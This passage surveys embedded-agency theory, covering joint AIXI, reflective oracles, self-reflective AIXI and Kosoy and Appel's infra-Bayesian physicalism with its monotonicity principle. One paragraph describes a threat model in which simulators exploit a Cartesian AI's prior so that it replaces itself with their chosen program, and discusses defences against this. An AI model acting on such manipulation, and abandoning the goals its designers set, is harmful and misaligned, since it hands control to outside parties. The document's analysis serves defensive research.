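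They also describe what an agent loses without realizability. Suppose, for example, that an agent's only two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. The agent starts with equal confidence in each, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. When heads are ten ahead, the agent favours the first hypothesis by about 4,800 to 1, and when tails are ten ahead, it favours the second by as much. With a fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

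Even so, the agent's total base-2 log score is at most one bit worse than that of its better hypothesis. AIXI has a similar guarantee against every computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, and an agent can predict fairly well while being badly wrong about hidden causes.

### The agent as bits on a tape

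Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the boundary between agent and environment altogether. They first let the two share storage, so that the environment could overwrite the agent's memory, and then had the environment perform all of the agent's computations. In the most extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world.

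This can represent the Heating Up game, since a world that runs the agent's code can respond to how much computing the code does. Soares objects that the theory takes as input a probability distribution over environments, which must already express our beliefs about the world. A designer who has such beliefs can use the theory to choose which agent to build, but naturalized induction was supposed to explain how to arrive at them. *Embedded Agency* raises a related objection, that although the theory places the agent inside the world, it defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who stands outside reality and chooses an agent to put in.

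Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think the extreme version captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. None of these objections refutes Orseau and Ring's description of an embedded agent, but that description lacks an account of how the agent should learn.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

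Wyeth and Hutter's own proposal is much closer to AIXI. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each hypothesis has to predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

This makes the agent's behaviour evidence about its world. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and the agent turns left 90% of the time under the first and 10% under the second. If the agent turns left, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis for joint AIXI, but stay even for ordinary AIXI.

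Joint AIXI's actions are too hard for its own hypotheses to predict. It picks the best action according to an uncomputable mixture of programs, and the mixture may contain no program that produces the same actions. The usual proof that a Solomonoff predictor learns the truth therefore doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter examine the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Joint AIXI can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some series of actions, it never settles on predicting the copy. The probability it gives to the whole run of percepts falls to zero, while AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number. AIXI's hypotheses include a program that copies its input, which predicts every percept correctly. Joint AIXI has no such program, because each of its hypotheses must produce the actions too. A hypothesis with random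 actions and copied percepts loses half its weight with every action, and it competes with hypotheses that predict the actions better but have the wrong rule for percepts.

Normalizing Joint AIXI's predictions is a small change that repairs this case. Its predicted probabilities, like AIXI's, can add up to less than one, so normalization divides each by their total. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0 become about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

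Together, the two results show that in the copying environment the probability of a wrong percept becomes negligible next to that of the right one, so the predictor must keep reserving some probability for the data to stop. If missing probability is interpreted as death, joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to dying, even though the environment never kills it.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. They also don't know how well joint AIXI would perform when it chooses its own actions, which may never be as unfavorable as those an adversary would choose.

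### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Another approach is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. The class must already contain the agents whose beliefs range over it. Adding the agent to an existing class doesn't work, because the new hypothesis changes the agent's beliefs and may change how it acts, in which case the hypothesis describes an agent that no longer exists.

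Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M prints a 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a "liar" machine to explain how the oracle avoids paradox. The liar asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the liar always prints 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the liar then always prints 1. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the liar prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is wrong.

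An agent can use the oracle to find any probability it needs by repeatedly halving the range, and ten questions are enough to find it to within a thousandth. The agent is then a machine that consults the oracle. If its hypotheses are all the machines of that kind, they include worlds that contain the agent and worlds that contain other agents like it. The hypothesis class is realizable, and the agent no longer has to treat its own actions as an adversary's.

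Wyeth combines this with joint prediction in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It predicts its later actions instead of assuming it will choose the best ones. In the nuclear site, it could learn that its actions go wrong after it enters certain rooms, and avoid those rooms.

An agent that doesn't assume it will choose well later can also miss good opportunities. In an example Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, jumping in has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump because it assumes it will make the best choice at every later step, but the same assumption also sends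 it back into the radioactive rooms.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent confident enough of its own future reasoning would act almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions and looks one step ahead, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the separate and joint predictions agree up to a constant factor, so the separation makes little difference. Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally needs an extra condition, which they expected to hold for all reasonable hypothesis classes. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and choose a programming language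 for which the agent never learns to act as well as its own beliefs allow, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses.

### A predictor that contains itself

Meulemans and colleagues set out a full theory of embedded agents that predict actions and percepts together. They extend reflective oracles to this setting and also define a new oracle, which answers whether the agent's own predictor, ρ, assigns a given bit a probability greater than p after a given history. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all the machines that can consult this oracle, subject to a limit on how often they do so. The oracle and predictor are thus defined in terms of each other, and the central theorem shows that a pair satisfying both definitions exists.

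When a machine never produces its next bit, a reflective oracle divides the missing probability arbitrarily between 0 and 1. The new predictor leaves that probability unassigned, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest reading it as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. The predictor can therefore represent death, whereas a reflective oracle replaces it with invented data. In exchange, all agents that use the new oracle must share one prior, and they can only approximate planning over an unlimited future.

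The theory also shows that an agent with a simplicity prior over whole universes should expect some of them to contain things like itself. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its environment consists of a copy of that policy plus 100 bits of other detail. Describing the policy and environment separately takes 2,100 bits, but a program for the whole universe can reuse the policy and needs only about 1,100. This universe is therefore roughly 2^1000 times as probable as it would be if the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment were independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior links some policies and environments in this way, and that the effect has no upper limit.

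This changes how the agent acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that believes it is facing its copy can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The same kind of reasoning can also trap the agent. If it believes that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, it never departs from that behaviour and never learns otherwise, even if the true universe is among its hypotheses.

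### Unlimited computation

Reflective oracles get around Soares's size argument by giving the agent and its world the same device, which can't be built. But Wyeth and Hutter note that a program exists whose guesses at a reflective oracle's answers converge on correct ones, although it can't tell when it has reached them. A reflective version of AIXI can therefore be implemented as a program that keeps improving as it runs, which is more than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. A real machine, however, has to stop computing and act at some point. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will probably lose realizability, and they don't know how much of the theory's benefit would remain.

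An agent with unlimited computation also has no reason to do much of what embedded agents do. Wyeth points out that it would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, and he no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited reasoning. He defends studying the unlimited case because some problems, such as a world that corrupts the agent's actions, have little to do with computing power. This defense is reasonable for the radioactive rooms, but it doesn't cover the original Heating Up game, which depends on how much the agent computes, or the question of why an agent would want a faster processor.

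More computing power wouldn't settle what it means for a world to embed an agent. In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, a universe is a program that prints actions and percepts in alternation, so the agent's inputs and outputs are already marked in every hypothesis. Unlike Cai, which had to find itself among the tiles, this agent never has to work out which part of the physics is its camera or its processor.

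## Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent does have to find itself in the physical world. Each hypothesis describes that world without singling out any camera or processor as the agent's. The agent works out which programs the universe would run if the hypothesis were true, and looks for its own program among them.

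### Beliefs as sets of distributions

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presented in 2020 as a way to learn without realizability. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything, including things the agent knows nothing about. As a result, an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong about the odd-numbered bits of a stream may also fail to learn the even-numbered ones, however regular they are. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

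Suppose, for example, that 60% of the even bits and a third of the odd bits are 1s. Hypothesis A gives the right frequency for the even bits but predicts that 90% of the odd bits are 1s. Hypothesis B predicts that 40% of the even bits and half of the odd bits are 1s. A is so wrong about the odd bits that the agent comes to favor B, and so mispredicts the even bits too.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe the even bits without specifying the odd ones. In this case, the set contains every distribution in which 60% of the even bits are 1s, regardless of the odd bits. The true source is in this set, even though the agent has no idea how the odd bits behave. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

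The agent judges an action by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set. Suppose a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Betting that the next even bit is a 1 has an expected value of 0.2 under every distribution in the set, so the agent accepts. Any bet on an odd bit has an expected value of −1 in the worst case, so the agent declines. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected result is at least as good as the worst case it planned for, a guarantee it would lose by averaging the set into a single distribution.

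### From physics to the programs that run

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory has three parts:

- Γ is the set of all ways to assign an output to every program the agent considers. The agent can't run them all, so it doesn't know which assignment is correct.
- Φ is the set of possible physical states, where a state can be a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one can describe atoms and another quantum fields.
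- Θ is a joint belief about both, which is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ. For example, Θ might include only pairs in which the number on a computer's screen matches the output of the program it is running.

The bridge transform takes Θ and adds a third item, α, the set of output assignments that the physical world leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later version of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every assignment in α gives 63, the universe runs that multiplication. If some give 63 and others 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

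In symbols, a distribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if

supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, and

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ.

The top line means that θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α (elΓ is the set of pairs with y in α). In the other line, the function s replaces the outputs y with other outputs, while id leaves α and the physical state x unchanged. Then χ deletes every triple whose new y is outside α, and pr drops α from the rest. The result must be a distribution in Θ. Deleting triples can bring the total weight below one, so the theory includes distributions whose total is less than one, and any distribution in Θ stays in Θ when scaled down, even to zero.

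A program runs if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. If θ leaves an output open, we must be able to change that output without changing the physical world or contradicting Θ.

### One program, one bit

In a simple example, a program prints 0 or 1, and a physical switch has positions 0 and 1. The agent has no idea which number the program prints. In the switch world, the switch always matches the output. In the coin world, a fair coin toss sets the switch, whatever the program prints. The table shows tests of two claims, that the program runs (α contains only the actual output) and that it doesn't (α contains both outputs), assuming the output is 0 and s changes it to 1.

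| World | Claim | Result of the substitution | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Doesn't run; switch at 0 | Output 1, switch at 0 | No |
| Switch | Runs; switch at 0 | Nothing left, since 1 is outside α | Yes |
| Coin | Doesn't run; switch at 0 or 1, 50% each | Output 1, switch at 0 or 1, 50% each | Yes |
| Coin | Runs; switch at 0 or 1, 50% each | Nothing left, since 1 is outside α | Yes |

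In the switch world the program must run, because the switch could not be at 0 if the output were 1. In the coin world it may or may not run. The transform never rules out that a program runs, which causes problems later.

There are also cases in between. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that the program doesn't run is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the physical distributions for the two outputs. (This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.) Suppose the switch matches the output 90% of the time. The distributions are then 90–10 and 10–90, so d is 0.8, and the probability that the program doesn't run is at most 20%. This makes sense because a switch that copies the output 80% of the time and follows a coin the other 20% also matches it 90% of the time.

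The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose the agent in the coin world already knows that the output is 0. Changing it to 1 contradicts Θ, so the program counts as running even though the switch is unrelated to the program. Giving each output a definite probability of 50% doesn't help, because changing every output to 0 would put all the weight on 0, and Θ allows only half. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian beliefs, more or less every program is always running.

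On this account, an agent's knowledge seems to determine which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so any mathematical fact it knows is recorded in the physical world. They suggest that "which programs run" may be objective in this sense, but leave the question open.

### How the agent finds itself

An agent's program takes its history of actions and observations as input and returns its next action. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers the actions its program might return after it sees one, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ depending on the action, the universe runs the program on that input, which means that the agent sees a red room. The agent has to know its own source code for this, but a program can obtain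 its own text through a standard programming trick called quining.

Cai needed a rule connecting tiles with colours. Here the observations are inputs to a program, and the bridge transform derives from Θ which inputs the program receives. Kosoy and Appel think a bridge rule for a real agent would probably be more complex than the laws of physics. Each extra bit of complexity leads Solomonoff induction to make at most one more mistake, but they point out that it can harm an agent far more. An agent that must guess an n-bit password before it gets any reward may need about 2^n attempts, which is about a million for 20 bits.

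The connection between physics and experience still has to be specified. It is now part of Θ, and a more complicated Θ takes more bits. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify the connection, Kosoy answered that the prior allows any connection and the agent narrows it down with evidence. But the connection no longer has to mention the agent. The history of a cellular automaton, for example, goes naturally with programs that compute how the automaton evolves. If the automaton contains a computer running the agent's code, the tiles depend mathematically on the agent's output. cousin_it's updateless agent finds its transistors the same way. The number of bits this saves is unknown, because Kosoy and Appel don't define a simplicity prior for such hypotheses.

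### What the agent wants

The agent's loss, which it tries to keep low, depends only on which computations the universe runs and what they output. For a single hypothesis, the loss of a policy π is

loss(π) = max Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α), over the θ in Br(Θ) consistent with π,

where the sum covers all pairs (y, α), θ(y, α) is the total weight of that pair over all physical states, and L is the loss the designer has chosen. With several hypotheses, the agent applies the bridge transform to each one separately and then averages the results using its prior. Averaging beforehand could hide a computation. If the switch matches the output under one hypothesis and always shows the opposite under another, the program runs under both, but in an even mixture of the two the switch reveals nothing about the output.

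The definition of "consistent with π" has to allow for the possibility that somebody runs the agent's program with false memories. If the agent were responsible for what it does in such a simulation, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. It is therefore responsible for an action only if the universe has also run its program on every earlier part of the same history, and the program output the actions it remembers.

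A selfish agent's loss concerns its own program. For example, it might want the universe to run that program on the experience of a nice bath. An agent that wants diamonds needs a program that simulates a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined, and it wants the universe to run simulations containing many diamonds. It can care about diamonds it never sees, and it keeps the same goal if its theory of physics later replaces atoms with quantum fields, because the new theory changes Φ but not Γ. The designer still has to write the program that defines a diamond, and Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right choice.

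This commits the agent to computationalism, the view that only the computation matters and not what carries it out, so a simulated diamond is as good as any other. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, and Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss can't really distinguish them.

### Copies, origins and simulations

Anthropic reasoning is inference from the fact that one exists. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so a hypothesis gains no weight by explaining how AIXI came to exist. A physicalist agent considers hypotheses under which the universe never runs its program, but these don't affect its decisions because nothing it does would make a difference if they were true. Hypotheses that make its existence likely therefore count for more. Hypotheses under which it has every possible experience usually count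 for little, because everything happens whatever it chooses.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't, so the number of identical copies makes no difference. The universe can still run the same program on different inputs, such as the sight of a red room and the sight of a green one. Kosoy asks us to imagine two servers running the same AI, first in separate rooms, then side by side, and finally merged into one machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors. There is no clear point at which the two copies become one.

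Kosoy and Appel also want to protect agents from manipulation by simulators. Suppose somebody in another universe simulates our AI and writes its observations into something simple to describe there, such as the spins of particular electrons. A Cartesian AI compares this simulation hypothesis with the ordinary one, which needs a long bridge rule to pick out the AI's camera. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, its prior probability is 2^100 times as high. The simulators can match our world until a critical moment, then make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program of their choosing. The AI would find out that the prediction was false only after replacing itself.

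A physicalist agent adds no complexity penalty for a bridge rule to either hypothesis, so the simulation hypothesis loses its advantage. Kosoy and Appel say that such attacks remain possible, but hope that an agent could defend itself by acting only when its leading hypotheses agree. Kosoy also conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with each other, which would stop an AI from concluding that it is in a simulation when its users have no reason to think so.

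Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI can't learn this, even though its prior includes every computable way of predicting its observations. They say the physicalist way has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI has no finite code to include because it is uncomputable. Kosoy later added that a Cartesian agent with access to a powerful enough computer might be able to discover physicalism on its own by running a short version of itself on that computer.

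### The monotonicity principle

In the coin world, the bridge transform left open whether the program runs. Suppose the program simulates a person in agony, and the agent's loss is 10 if the universe runs it and 0 otherwise. The agent plans for the worst case, which is always that the program runs. Its expected loss is therefore 10 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prevent the simulation.

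The resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that an agent's loss may never increase because the universe runs more computations. Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It can prefer either colour, but seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both must be the best. Death is therefore always the worst outcome for a selfish agent. Other agents must regard the destruction of everything they care about as the worst outcome, and can never object to the creation of a separate world, however miserable.

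The principle comes from how the theory treats more detailed descriptions. Quantum fields might turn out to be a rough description of something finer, and the finer processes might run programs that don't appear in the rough description. So the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running.

People do seem to think that some worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider four explanations, starting with the one they find most plausible:

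- People aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution didn't need them to be, and their preferences may call for a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death may really be a belief in some kind of afterlife.
- The principle is correct and we should accept its consequences.

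They also argue that an AI that learned a person's preferences and forced them to fit the principle would usually still do what the person wanted. The AI would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, but by then something else would already have failed. It might settle a conflict between users by making a separate world for each, even if Alice's world contained atrocities against Bob. In a review of the work about a year later, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

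In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, David Matolcsi argues that the problem goes beyond physicalism. His example is an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. He assumes that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person grows more slowly than the number of copies. If it grows with the square root of the number, for instance, the first copy adds 1 to the total, but one more on top of a trillion adds only 0.0000005. An agent that assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed will suppose that places such as the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of these tortured copies. It won't suppose that they contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good, so it will count the ice cream as outweighing one more tortured copy.

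Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. She is right that the argument needs this assumption, since an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain laws that rule out torture inside quarks. But physicalism makes this assumption, so Matolcsi's example still counts against the 2021 theory. Kosoy defends the assumption because it makes the theory behave well mathematically when descriptions become more detailed. She conjectures that learning depends on this behaviour.

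### Dropping the principle

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the restriction by replacing the bridge transform with a version called the conservative bridge transform. This version starts with the distributions in Br(Θ) that leave as many outputs open as possible, adds those that result from changing the open outputs, and then adds the mixtures. In the coin world, this leaves only distributions in which the program doesn't run. An agent that assigns a loss of 10 to the simulated agony now has a reason to choose the coin world over the switch world.

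It also has a reason to be careful about what it computes. To predict how a person would react to something terrible, it could use rough rules to narrow down the answer without fully simulating the person. Ogren notes that too much of this caution might interfere with learning.

Under the conservative transform, a more precise belief can add new possibilities to the result, which never happens in the original theory. In the coin world, the agent is certain that the program isn't running while it doesn't know the program's output, but becomes certain that the program is running once it learns that the output is 0. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021. They described it as an easy way to escape the principle, but they expected this kind of failure to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren acknowledges the failure but doesn't show that the agent can still learn despite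 it.

### Proofs and hopes

Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists and that dropping α from the result gives back the original belief. They also prove that a more detailed description of the physical world can reveal further computations but never removes one that was certain to run. In worlds that do have a Cartesian boundary, a selfish physicalist agent assigns each policy the same loss as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would, provided that nothing in the world simulates the agent on histories that didn't happen. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every belief that meets the theory's consistency conditions, including beliefs that certain programs aren't running.

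These proofs assume finite sets of programs and physical states. It also wasn't obvious how the original theory could include quantum mechanics, which doesn't describe the world as a probability distribution over states. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later outlined a way to include it, but called the framework "still somewhat tentative". In the version Kosoy described to Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual quantum probabilities, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the values are correlated.

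Neither version has a proof that the agent learns. Such a proof is usually a regret bound, which limits how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Kosoy expects that at least a simple bound is possible, under which an agent should do about as well as if it had already known which universe it is in, provided an experiment with little downside would reveal this. Kosoy and Appel call their rule about false memories tentative until they have a result of this kind. Even then, the guarantee would require uncorrupted memory, so it wouldn't cover the robot whose memory radiation has altered. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory "the biggest hole" in the theory now that the monotonicity principle is gone.
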